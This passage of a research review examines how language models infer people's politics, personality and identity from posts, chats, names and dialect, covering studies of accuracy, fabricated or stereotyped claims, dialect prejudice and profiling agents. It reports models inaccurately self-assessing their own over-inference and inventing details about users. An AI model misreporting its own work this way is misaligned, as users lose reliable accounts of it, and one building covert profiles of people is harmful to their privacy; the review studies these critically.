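For the first test, the researchers created 48 accounts for invented people, half of them liberal and half conservative. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each account to suit its owner's age, sex, class and politics, and assistants published them over 15 days. X suspended 21 of the accounts. GPT-4o then correctly identified the politics of 48% of the remaining 27. o3 and Llama did so for 52%, although Llama got every conservative account wrong.

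Accuracy varied widely with small changes in the request. Depending on the wording and on whether the researchers supplied a username or a link, GPT-4o scored from 41% to 62% and o3 from 38% to 62%. None of these results is clearly different from guessing, because with only 27 accounts, coin flips would score between about 31% and 69% in 19 tests out of 20.

This may be because the models never saw most of the posts. The accounts had been private until 24 hours before the test, and in a pilot the researchers had found most models needed 24 to 48 hours to pick up new content. A lack of clues in the posts was probably not the reason, since one liberal pensioner's account included the line "Climate denial is generational theft", and posts on several conservative accounts mentioned church and the flag.

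The models answered even for suspended accounts, where they could see only a name and a profile picture, and they were about as accurate on politics for these accounts as for the others. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the models were relying on names and pictures. For politics, the models may equally have been guessing without useful evidence. Fixing this error does not require better evidence, because a model can answer "don't know". The prompts also contributed to the error, since they listed the possible answers and did not include "don't know".

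The second test used 1,384 real accounts whose owners had described their politics in a 2018 survey. GPT-4o correctly classified 59% of the owners as liberal, moderate or conservative, and o3 correctly classified 42%. Both models were less accurate on politics than on age, gender or social class. GPT-4o was significantly worse at classifying conservatives than liberals or moderates.

The 59% figure may overstate how well GPT-4o can infer political views. The researchers had combined three of the survey's five answers, from "somewhat liberal" to "somewhat conservative", into "moderate", so a system that called everyone moderate might have scored higher. They also tried six ways of asking, and 59% was GPT-4o's best result. When they gave it a link instead of a username and changed nothing else, its accuracy fell to 34%, about the same as random guessing among three answers. However, some participants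 may have changed their views since 2018, in which case some guesses scored as wrong would have been correct.

Alizadeh and colleagues found that the models did better overall on the real accounts than on the invented ones, and they suggest that older, more active accounts provide richer evidence. They also warn of a possible bias against people who post little. Accuracy differed between men and women among the invented accounts, but this difference largely disappeared among the real ones.

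### Personality

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the last 200 Facebook posts of each of 1,000 myPersonality users. The models' scores for the Big Five traits correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average. An earlier model trained specifically on such posts had reached 0.37. Most of the correlations were close to their maximum after far fewer than 200 posts, so longer histories would probably not have helped much. On several traits, the models' scores were further from the questionnaire scores for men than for women, although the models ranked men against each other about as well as they ranked women.

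Newer models did no better in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo and Settanni, 2025), a study of 1,214 Italian Facebook users. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read two years of each person's posts. Even when the researchers averaged the two models' scores over several periods, the correlations with people's own answers to a personality test were only 0.18 for neuroticism, 0.27 for extraversion and 0.31 for openness. The test had only ten questions, making it noisier than the 100-question test used in 2023, so the models may have improved more than these figures suggest.

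*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, on longer and more personal texts. These were transcripts of interviews in which 518 American adults talked about stress, coping and recent events, for about 3,000 words on average. Even with this material, no correlation between a model's estimates and a trait reached 0.30. However, the researchers had removed punctuation and common English words from the transcripts, which may have deprived the models of useful evidence.

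*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same interviews, kept the transcripts in conversational form, but the results were no better. GPT-5 mini's correlations ranged from −0.09 for extraversion to 0.16 for conscientiousness. Asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference.

The researchers also trained a similar model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its correlations rose to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. The transcripts therefore appeared to contain a great deal of information about these traits that GPT-5 mini had failed to use, which would make most of its failure a model error.

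Another possible explanation is that the trained model did well by recognising which group a person belonged to. The participants came from five earlier studies, which included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and the interview questions differed between studies. Recognising the group would help only if average scores also differed between groups. A simpler method predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 people (a correlation of 0.58) than after training on 414 (0.48), which might be because it had quickly learned something easy, such as recognising the groups. Checking this would require testing the model within a single group.

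Openness remained unpredictable even after this training, with correlations slightly below zero. This was partly because the questionnaire had only two questions per trait, and its reliability for openness was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that reliability, even a perfect judge of openness would be expected to correlate with the questionnaire at no more than about 0.65, the square root of 0.43, so noise alone doesn't explain a correlation near zero.

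Other researchers have also found that training helps. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained on Reddit posts outperformed zero-shot GPT-4o by 45% on average. But they treated every post as a separate case, so the same person's posts could appear in both the training and test data, and the trained models may have benefited from recognising authors. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that zero-shot models were the worst at scoring open-ended answers, and that agreement with people's own scores rose as researchers tailored the models to the task.

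Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, obtained much better results without any such training. Their participants either recorded whatever was on their minds or kept daily video diaries. Seven commercial models scored the transcripts, and their scores agreed with the participants' self-ratings at least as well as ratings by friends and relatives usually do. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

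The University of Michigan said in its press release, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, that the AI's scores often matched people's self-ratings more closely than ratings from friends or family did. It acknowledged further down that the study had not tested this comparison. The figures for friends and family apparently came from earlier research on other people.

These findings are good evidence that zero-shot models can judge personality. But the study covered only a little over 160 people, who had supplied their thoughts at length for researchers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such unprompted talk may reveal more than answers to an interviewer. If so, it should also reveal more than a handful of posts written for friends.

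### When models agree with each other

Checking a chatbot's verdict by asking it again or trying a different chatbot can be misleading, because verdicts from the same model or from different models agree with each other much more than they agree with the people they describe. The table shows the range of agreement across the five traits, where 1 is perfect.

| Study | Same model, asked again | Different models | The person's own answers |
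|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 0.73 to 0.96 | – | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| Marengo and Settanni | – | 0.58 to 0.83 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.54 to 0.76 | below 0.30 |

High agreement means the models interpret a text in the same way. If they all wrongly associate certain writing habits with extraversion, they will make the same mistakes about the same people.

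Averaging the scores of many models therefore helps less than one might hope. Suppose each model's scores have a correlation of *v* with people's own answers and *ρ* with every other model's scores. The average of *k* models then has a correlation with people's answers of

*v*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

which approaches *v*/√*ρ* as *k* grows. In the Italian study, the two models' scores for extraversion had a correlation of 0.83 with each other, and their average had a correlation of 0.27 with people's answers. By this formula, adding any number of similar models would raise the 0.27 only to about 0.28. For neuroticism, where the models agreed less, it would raise 0.18 to about 0.21.

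*What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) presents a benchmark of 50 social media users and 28 personal attributes. Its creators had three recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3 and Qwen3.6-Plus) label each attribute and used the majority vote as the correct answer. A model can therefore score well by making the same mistakes as those models.

Asking the people themselves is harder but more informative. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026), adolescents donated their private Instagram messages and completed eight questionnaires, including measures of mental health. Ten reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, then predicted each person's responses from the messages. The researchers also compared the written reasoning for better and worse predictions to see how the models had chosen and interpreted evidence.

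### Agents that assemble profiles

In most of these studies, researchers collected the texts and gave them to a model. AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps using tools such as a web browser, can also collect the texts. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system of four agents that divide the work of retrieving a pseudonymous user's public activity, extracting personal details and combining them into a profile. They tested it on two real data sets and one synthetic one, and consider it effective enough to threaten the privacy of people who post under pseudonyms.

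*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links every guess to the posts behind it. The system inferred 86.7% of attributes correctly on SynthPAI, a benchmark of invented users, and 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit posts. Strong text-only systems scored within two percentage points of it on SynthPAI, so a version without the links would have done about as well. The links are meant to help people find and rewrite the few posts that expose them.

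Agents can partly make up for signals that reveal little by gathering more of them, but the high scores are for inferring attributes such as age, income and occupation. These have definite answers, and people often mention details that point to them, such as a school reunion or a night shift. An agent that finds someone's occupation may still have no good evidence about their views on immigration.

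A prediction can be wrong even when the system cites evidence for it. GraphProfiler cited evidence for over 98% of its predictions, yet about 13% of its predictions on SynthPAI were wrong. If it cited evidence at the same rate on SynthPAI, at least 11% of its predictions there were wrong despite having a citation. A reviewer would have to read the cited posts and judge whether they support the prediction.

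### Intentions

Researchers use "intention recognition" for a much narrower task than predicting what a person will do. In *Characterizing Social Media Behavior under Limited Observability* (Wang, 2026), language models describe the intention behind a social media post, and the evaluation measures how closely their wording matches a reference description. A model could score highly by reproducing a reference that is wrong about the post's author.

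*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) found that language models usually detected disinformation better when they were made to consider the malicious aims behind it. This is useful for judging a text, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell that someone plans to join a protest or commit a crime.

There appears to be no published test comparing what a language model predicts from people's ordinary posts with what those people later did. Claims that a model can detect a stranger's plans therefore have much less support than claims that it can infer party or personality, where researchers have checked at least some of the guesses against the correct answers.

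### Estimates for groups

Wrong guesses about individuals do not always cancel out in a total, but researchers can correct the total without correcting every guess. Cerina and Duch (2026) did this for the 2020 US presidential election in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*. They sampled social media accounts that had recently posted about the main candidates and used a language model to record each user's likely background and vote, as if the user had answered a survey.

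People who post about candidates are not typical voters, so simply counting these votes would give a misleading result. Cerina and Duch instead used multilevel regression and poststratification, a standard polling method. A statistical model first estimates how each type of person in each state votes, for instance women over 65 in Ohio. The researchers then weight each type by its share of the state's population. Cerina and Duch also corrected for the bias of online samples, and their state estimates were about as accurate as those of FiveThirtyEight, a site that combined many polls.

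This does not help with individuals, as a simpler correction shows. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users vote Democratic and 400 vote Republican, and a model mislabels 20% of each group. It will label 560 users as Democrats, of whom 480 are Democrats and 80 are Republicans. A researcher who knows the error rate can write the true Democratic share as *p* and solve 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.56, which gives *p* = 0.6. The group estimate is now exactly right, but 200 people are still mislabeled, and the calculation does not identify them.

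## Experiments on how language models go wrong about people

Experiments can show how a model goes wrong about people, while an accuracy score measures only how often it does. Because researchers decide exactly what to tell the model, they can check each of its statements against that information, or change one detail about a person, such as a name or a dialect, and see whether the answer changes.

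### Claims without evidence

Over-inference means claiming more about a person than the evidence supports. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured it in *The Personalization Mirage* using MirageBench, a benchmark of 150 invented people. Each person has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, hobbies and living situation, but the models saw only three facts about them, worded like casual remarks to an AI assistant.

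The models then carried out six tasks for each persona, as if the persona were their user. They wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chose a $100 birthday gift, described the user's home, and named the user's biggest source of stress. The twelve models ranged from GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in 2026. Their responses contained 143,616 claims about the personas, or about 13 per response.

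Another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, sorted every claim into one of four classes. The shares below are averages across the 12 models.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a fact | A user who enjoyed a climbing trip likes rock climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | A user watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
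| Stereotype | Relies on what is typical of a group or occupation | A software engineer's apartment is modern and functional | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure | 31.1% |

Stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference. Together they made up 41.6% of claims on average, ranging from 35.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Every model made more fabricated claims than stereotyped ones.

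One of the personas, Alex Chen, shows how this happens. Alex is a 28-year-old software engineer who is introverted but friendly, cooks Italian food and reads science fiction. The models learned only that Alex works at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat called Pixel that knocked over a cup of coffee. Those details are enough for a model to suggest a climbing chalk bag as a birthday present, but they reveal almost nothing about Alex's home. A model that describes the home anyway has to rely on what it associates with software engineers or make something up.

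Over-inference followed this pattern across the six tasks. It was lowest for gifts (27.0%) and dating profiles (28.5%), where a model can build on stated hobbies. It was higher for weekend plans (38.7%), sources of stress (39.8%), letters of recommendation (48.2%) and homes (57.8%). The letters contained few stereotypes but many invented details, probably because such letters usually praise specific achievements and the models had been given none.

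Not knowing what Alex's apartment looks like is a signal limit, but presenting an invented one as Alex's is a model error.

The judge counted an unsupported claim as over-inference even when it happened to match the persona's profile, so the figures don't measure how often the models were wrong. Sun and colleagues also counted claims that the task presupposed, such as that a user asking for a weekend itinerary was planning a trip. The instructions told the models to be "specific and personalized", and some requests, such as describing a home the assistant had never seen, invited a guess, so a model asked a plain question about a stranger might invent less.

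Of the personas, 50 matched common stereotypes, 50 defied them, and 50 did neither. Derek Park, a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts heavy weights, is one of those who defied them. Over-inference was 44.8% for the stereotypical personas and 37.0% for the ones that defied stereotypes, and every model showed a gap in this direction. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that stereotypes cause part of the problem. However, the rate for the neutral personas was 43.9%, almost as high as for the stereotypical ones. Unusual facts, such as Derek's 500-pound deadlift, may instead have given the models more to write about, so that they invented less.

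### Asking for the evidence

Sun and colleagues also gave the models the same facts and asked them to list everything they could reasonably infer. The models had to briefly explain their reasoning for each item and mark whether it was stated directly in the facts. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these items incorrect, depending on the model. Much of the over-inference in the six tasks therefore seems to come from the tasks the models were performing, rather than from an inability to tell evidence from guesswork.

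These numbers probably overstate the improvement. Sun and colleagues do not define "incorrect" for the lists, but their instructions for judging the six tasks use the word for claims that contradict the persona's full profile. If it means the same here, a groundless guess that happened to be true, or that the profile did not cover, would not count as incorrect. A fair comparison would check the lists for unsupported claims too. Even so, the result gives users a reason to ask a model what evidence it has for its claims about someone.

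### Models' reports about themselves

After each task, Sun and colleagues asked the model to sort its own claims into the same four classes. Models with lower self-reported rates of over-inference tended to have higher rates according to the judge. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate, 13.0%, but the highest rate according to the judge, 48.7%. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest self-reported rate, 58.2%, but the judge put it at 43.1%, close to the average.

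A likely reason is that models apply different standards when checking their own claims. Suppose a strict model makes 30 unsupported claims in every 100 and flags all of them plus 15 acceptable ones, while a lenient model makes 50 and flags only 15. Their self-reported rates would be 45% and 15%, so anyone who chose the model with the lower rate would get the worse one.

Each model's reports can still help identify its own worst responses. If the lenient model flags five claims in one response and none in another, the response with five is probably more worth checking. Sun and colleagues checked whether each model reported more over-inference in the half of its responses where the judge found the most. The AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 across models, and nine of the 12 reached at least 0.74. GPT-4o's confidence ratings were similarly useful when it guessed people's political party.

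The evidence that self-reports mislead comparisons between models is weaker. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between reported and judged over-inference was −0.60, but the margin of error ran from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Much of the correlation also depends on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models with the lowest self-reported rates. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of −0.33. The results do show that a low self-reported rate is not evidence that one model is safer than another.

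### Inferences that stay in memory

Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations, so an unsupported guess can influence later answers. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues gave each model three facts about a persona and then eight messages, asking it to update its notes after each one. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message to 125 after the last. For nine of the 12 models, the notes grew by a roughly constant amount with each update.

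The five models whose notes grew fastest removed at most 5% of their entries per round. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano removed 70% to 82%, effectively rewriting their notes each time. Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5, for instance, recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round two and kept the entry after the persona described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in round seven.

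The pilot covered only two personas, and its instructions encouraged the notes to grow by telling the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The growth doesn't show what models would do with more freedom. The instructions also don't explain why the models failed to remove contradicted entries, since they allowed it. How often this failure happens is unknown, because two short conversations offer few chances for a contradiction.

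### How reliable the judge was

All the over-inference rates depend on a single AI judge. To check it, Sun and colleagues had one person classify 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers or the names of the models. The person and the judge chose the same class for 89.8% of these claims, and agreed for 95.0% of them on whether the claim was over-inference.

When the judge and the human annotator disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. The judge labelled 200 of the 400 claims as supported, and the annotator rejected 14 of them. It labelled the other 200 as over-inference, and the annotator accepted six of those. Applying the annotator's standards to the whole benchmark would raise the average over-inference rate from 41.6% to about 46%. The judge therefore does not seem to have exaggerated the problem, though another annotator might have assessed the claims differently.

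The judge could also favour models that resemble it. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company, had the second-lowest rate. Nothing in the results points to favouritism, but ruling it out would require a second judge from another developer.

### What models assume from a name or a label

MirageBench mostly covers topics such as hobbies, pets and homes. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) studied more sensitive attributes in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*. They gave four models from 2024 either a name or a label such as "Hispanic male", asked for profiles of such people, and recorded the politics, religion and sexual orientation that the models chose.

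The researchers distinguished two kinds of bias and found both in the models. Stereotype bias means consistently giving a group the same trait, and deviation bias means producing a mix of traits that differs from the real population's. Given only a name, GPT-4o-mini portrayed 499 of 500 men and all 500 women as liberal. When the researchers described people as Baby Boomers instead, Llama 3.1 70B portrayed all of them as conservative, while GPT-4o-mini still portrayed 82% as liberal. Cohere's Command R+ portrayed 70% of people labelled male as conservative, compared with 18% of those labelled female.

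Giving everyone the most common answer can be the most accurate strategy, even though its guesses won't match the population. But this strategy doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's choices. The published effect sizes imply that only about 26% of men were liberal in the real-world figures that Wang and colleagues used, so calling every man liberal would be wrong about three times in four. It also doesn't explain why all four models, when given names, labelled most people gay or bisexual.

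These results show what models write when given almost no information, which may differ from what they would answer if asked to guess. A model writing a profile may produce an interesting character rather than its best guess. The models tested are also two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The results also depend on which cue indicates a person's group. GPT-4o-mini made 80% of people Jewish and 4% Christian when the researchers used names associated with White people, but made all of them Christian when they used the label "White" instead. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found this kind of inconsistency more widely. Models responded more similarly to different groups described by the same kind of cue than to one group described by different cues. An experiment that uses only names therefore cannot establish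 how a model treats a group in general.

### When topics override what people say

Models can give weight to stereotypes even when these contradict what a user has said about their own gender or race. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested this with 14,000 simulated conversations and three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of which were stereotypically associated with a particular group. In some conversations, the user first stated their age, gender, race or social class.

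The researchers used linear probes to detect what the models had inferred about users, even when the models did not mention it. These probes are simple classifiers trained to recognise a user's group from the numbers inside a model as it processes a conversation. When users had not stated their race, the probe for Gemma classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of those about neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

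Direct questions would not have revealed this, because the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases when the simulated user asked "What is my race?" or something similar. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, the simulated user asked Llama for a story about a festival from their culture, and it described Korean street food and K-pop.

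When users stated their identity, the effect was smaller but did not always disappear. The clearest failures came from Gemma when the topics clashed with the stated identity. For users who said they were White or non-binary, among others, the probe found the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama did better, but the probe still found the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. These are clear model errors because the correct answer was in the conversation.

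A probe can show that information is present inside a model, but this does not prove that the model uses it. However, when the topics clashed with the user's stated gender, Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the problem by adjusting the models' internal numbers towards the group the user had stated. They had less success with users who had not stated a group, because adjusting them towards "no information" made answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often. The conversations came from templates and the models were small, so the percentages may not apply to the larger models most people use.

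### Judging character from dialect

The best-known experiment on dialect is now mainly of historical interest, because the newest model it tested was an early version of GPT-4. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 model versions tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and in standard American English. One set contained 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. In one pair, the African American English tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the standard American English tweet began "I am so happy".

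The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective. For an adjective *x*, they could then compare the two versions with

log [*P*(*x* | African American English) / *P*(*x* | standard English)].

A positive value means that the model associates the adjective more strongly with speakers of African American English. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists GPT-4's five strongest associations with these speakers as "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers explicitly asked GPT-4 about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

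The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

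The experiment forced the models to choose a verdict, but a tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of a crime, so neither conviction rate was justified. Dialect also made the verdicts harsher for one group.

Larger models were better at processing African American English but showed stronger prejudice against its speakers. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-3.5's statements about African Americans more positive but had no clear effect on its associations with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers had filtered out and trained against open racism without checking for hidden racism.

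### Later tests of dialect

Later studies have found similar prejudice in newer models and other languages. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, with 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects and their standard German translations. The models read a pair of texts and decided, for example, which writer should visit a job stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers.

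Bui and colleagues scored the decisions from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and 1 means every decision follows the stereotype. For decisions about education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, so it followed the stereotype about 95% of the time. Larger models were again more biased than smaller ones from the same family. On nearly every trait, the models judged dialect writers more harshly than writers of standard German texts with random mistakes added, so errors in the text were not enough to explain the results.

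A score near 1 shows that a bias is consistent, but not that it is strong, because the models had to send one writer to each stall and even a slight preference could decide every case the same way. Comparing two people may also strengthen the preference. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models saw both tweets together instead of one at a time, the gap in ratings between the dialects grew for most traits. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by 52% on average.

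This matters because recruiters and others often use AI systems to rank people against each other. The size of the effect is uncertain, because other versions of Llama did not consistently show it when the dialect was unlabelled. The models also rated the tweets, not their authors, so a low score for being articulate may partly reflect the quality of the writing.

Both studies found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, and both present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models were more positive when the group was named. The findings may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group while the later studies named a dialect. Developers have probably trained their models more carefully on questions about race than about dialect. Attempts to remove dialect bias have had mixed results. When Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama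 to give both versions of a tweet the same score, the gap shrank for some traits and grew for others.

Part of the cause may lie in the training data and in reward models, which steer a language model's training by scoring its answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found African American English in no more than 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models often give higher scores to text in standard English.

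### Misread language

A model can also go wrong earlier, by misunderstanding what someone wrote. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found signs that poor comprehension and harsh judgement go together. They gave ten open models 260 sentences in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and measured how strongly the models associated each speaker with words that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

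The models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with negative words more strongly than they did standard American English, and Nigerian Standard English less strongly. They also predicted text in African American English and Pidgin least accurately. Average perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, was 243 for African American English, 195 for Pidgin, 71 for standard American English and 46 for Nigerian Standard English. Across the four varieties, perplexity and negative associations had a correlation of 0.92.

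Four points are too few to establish a general rule, and the average differences were small, only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial details such as a favourite colour. A language model also wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them. Still, the result for roommates does look like confusion, because Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, by almost the same amount. A model with a clear stereotype would probably make one more likely and the other less likely.

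Better comprehension might remove this kind of confusion, but probably not the prejudice. In the 2024 experiment, the models that processed African American English best were also the most prejudiced against its speakers.

Translation can change how a model judges someone even when the meaning stays the same. In that experiment, the standard English tweets were translations of the originals, yet the models judged the two sets of speakers differently. An agency that translates posts before analysing them may reach different conclusions than if it had analysed the originals. Transcription carries a similar risk. Abdullah and Orji cite research showing that official court transcribers made enough mistakes with African American English to distort the legal record.

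No published test appears to measure how often current models misjudge a person because they misread irony, quotation, reclaimed slurs or religious phrases. Most of the experiments above avoided the problem by using plain statements, templates or encyclopedia articles.

Models could avoid some of these mistakes. If a post puts a politician's words in quotation marks, attributing them to the user is the model's error. But if the software that collects posts strips out the quotation marks, even a perfect model may be unable to tell whose words they are. It may also be unable to tell whether a post read on its own, such as the invented user's post about "our brilliant senators", is ironic.

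Reclaimed slurs are harder to interpret, because a word that is an insult from an outsider can be friendly between members of the group it once targeted. A model may first have to guess whether the author belongs to that group, and a wrong guess will lead it to misjudge the author's attitudes. Dialect could add to the problem, since Abdullah and Orji also cite evidence that systems for detecting toxic language flag African American English more often than standard English with the same meaning.

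A language model may assign someone a religion because it treats a common religious phrase as a statement of belief. Many people say "thank God" without being religious, and Arabic speakers of different faiths say "inshallah" ("God willing") about everyday plans. Literal translation makes this mistake more likely because it can make a routine expression look like a declaration of faith.

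## Surveys that check inferred profiles with the people profiled

If a model wrongly infers that someone is religious because they wrote "thank God", that person could correct it in one sentence. Few of the tests described so far showed people the model's inferences about them. Researchers instead compared guesses with separately collected answers or with proxies, which can make a wrong guess count as right. People can also spot errors that no benchmark has a label for, such as an inference based on a message that a relative typed.

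People can also misjudge their own profiles. They may reject a true description because it is unwelcome, or accept a vague one that would fit almost anyone. A survey's results therefore depend heavily on whether researchers show people a profile and ask if it is right, or ask people about themselves and compare their answers with a profile they have not seen.

### Political labels on Facebook

In September 2018, the Pew Research Center asked 963 American Facebook users to open the page where the company listed the categories it had assigned them for advertisers. Most (74%) had not known the list existed. Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, reported that Facebook had given 51% of these users a political label. Of those, 35% were labelled conservative, 34% liberal and 29% moderate.

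Among users with a label, 73% said it described their politics very or somewhat accurately, and 27% said it did not. Labelled users who called themselves moderate were the most likely to reject their label, with 36% doing so, compared with 25% of conservatives and 20% of liberals. This fits the Reddit and Flemish results, where people in the centre were also the hardest to classify.

The 73% can't be compared with the accuracy figures in earlier sections. Someone who leans slightly left could call either "liberal" or "moderate" somewhat accurate. Facebook's categories also drew on information people had given the site, so some labels may have repeated a stated view. Pew gave nobody a false label for comparison, so the survey can't show how many people would have accepted one.

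Facebook also gave 21% of users a "multicultural affinity", meaning that their activity resembled that of people interested in, for example, African American or Hispanic culture. Of these users, 60% said they felt a strong affinity with the group, but 39% said they did not belong to it, so anyone who took the label to mean a user's race or ethnicity would have been wrong about them.

### Party guesses in voter files

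American political campaigns buy voter files, commercial databases that combine official voting records with consumer data and the vendor's own guesses about each person. In 2018, Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues matched files from five vendors to members of a Pew survey panel (*Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*). They compared each vendor's guess about a member's party with what that member had said in surveys, so how plausible a guess sounded could not affect whether it matched.

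In the Pew Research Center's results, the five vendors' guesses about party matched people's own answers 67% of the time on average, ranging from 59% for the worst vendor to 76% for the best. All five were better at identifying Democrats than Republicans. The best vendor correctly identified 85% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans.

The vendors had much more data than a few likes or a short text. They used demographic data and voting histories, and about half of American adults live in states that record party when people register to vote. Even so, some of the errors look avoidable. The least accurate vendor classified 20% of people as independents, although only 3% said they leaned towards neither party. Overuse of that label therefore accounts for at least 17 of its 41 percentage points of error. The most accurate vendor also found the largest share of the panel in its records, so its lead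 did not come from covering only the people who were easiest to find.

Vendors also predicted who would vote in 2016, so Pew's study is one of the few checks on predictions of what people will do. One vendor expected 27% of the quarter it rated least likely to vote to turn out, but 68% did. Yet when Pew weighted the panel by any vendor's turnout scores, its estimate of Hillary Clinton's lead fell from 7 points to 3 or 4, closer to the actual 2.

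The turnout records also show that people can be unreliable about themselves. Pew counted panel members as voters if any of the five files recorded their vote. It found no record for about 34% of eligible adults, and roughly a third of them had said they voted. The files may have missed some votes, but Pew attributes part of the gap to people wanting to appear dutiful. Many of these people would presumably reject a profile that correctly listed them as nonvoters. Igielnik and colleagues trust people's answers about party more, because people feel less pressure to give a particular answer.

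### Inferences from people's own chats

Both Pew studies predate today's language models. Later studies have asked people to check such models' inferences about them, but the main ones don't report results for political party separately.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, had 18 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT upload their chat histories. One model extracted facts from up to 100 recent conversations per person, and a stronger one, GPT-5.1, drew conclusions that went beyond those facts. The system produced 411 inferences per person from an average of 208 messages. Participants then rated about 12 of these inferences on five-point scales and could see the messages behind them. Participants had picked half of them because they stood out, and the system had picked the other half because it scored them as especially sensitive.

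Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate. That figure may not hold for the thousands they did not rate, because the 215 were not a random sample. It is also compatible with the high rates of over-inference in MirageBench, which counted unsupported claims as over-inference even if they were true.

An outside reader would have struggled to detect some of the errors. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Another had brainstormed ideas for a course and found "acting" listed as a personal interest. The system also drew inferences from messages that someone else had typed on a shared account. A better model might recognise a pasted job description, but the text may contain no sign that a different person was typing.

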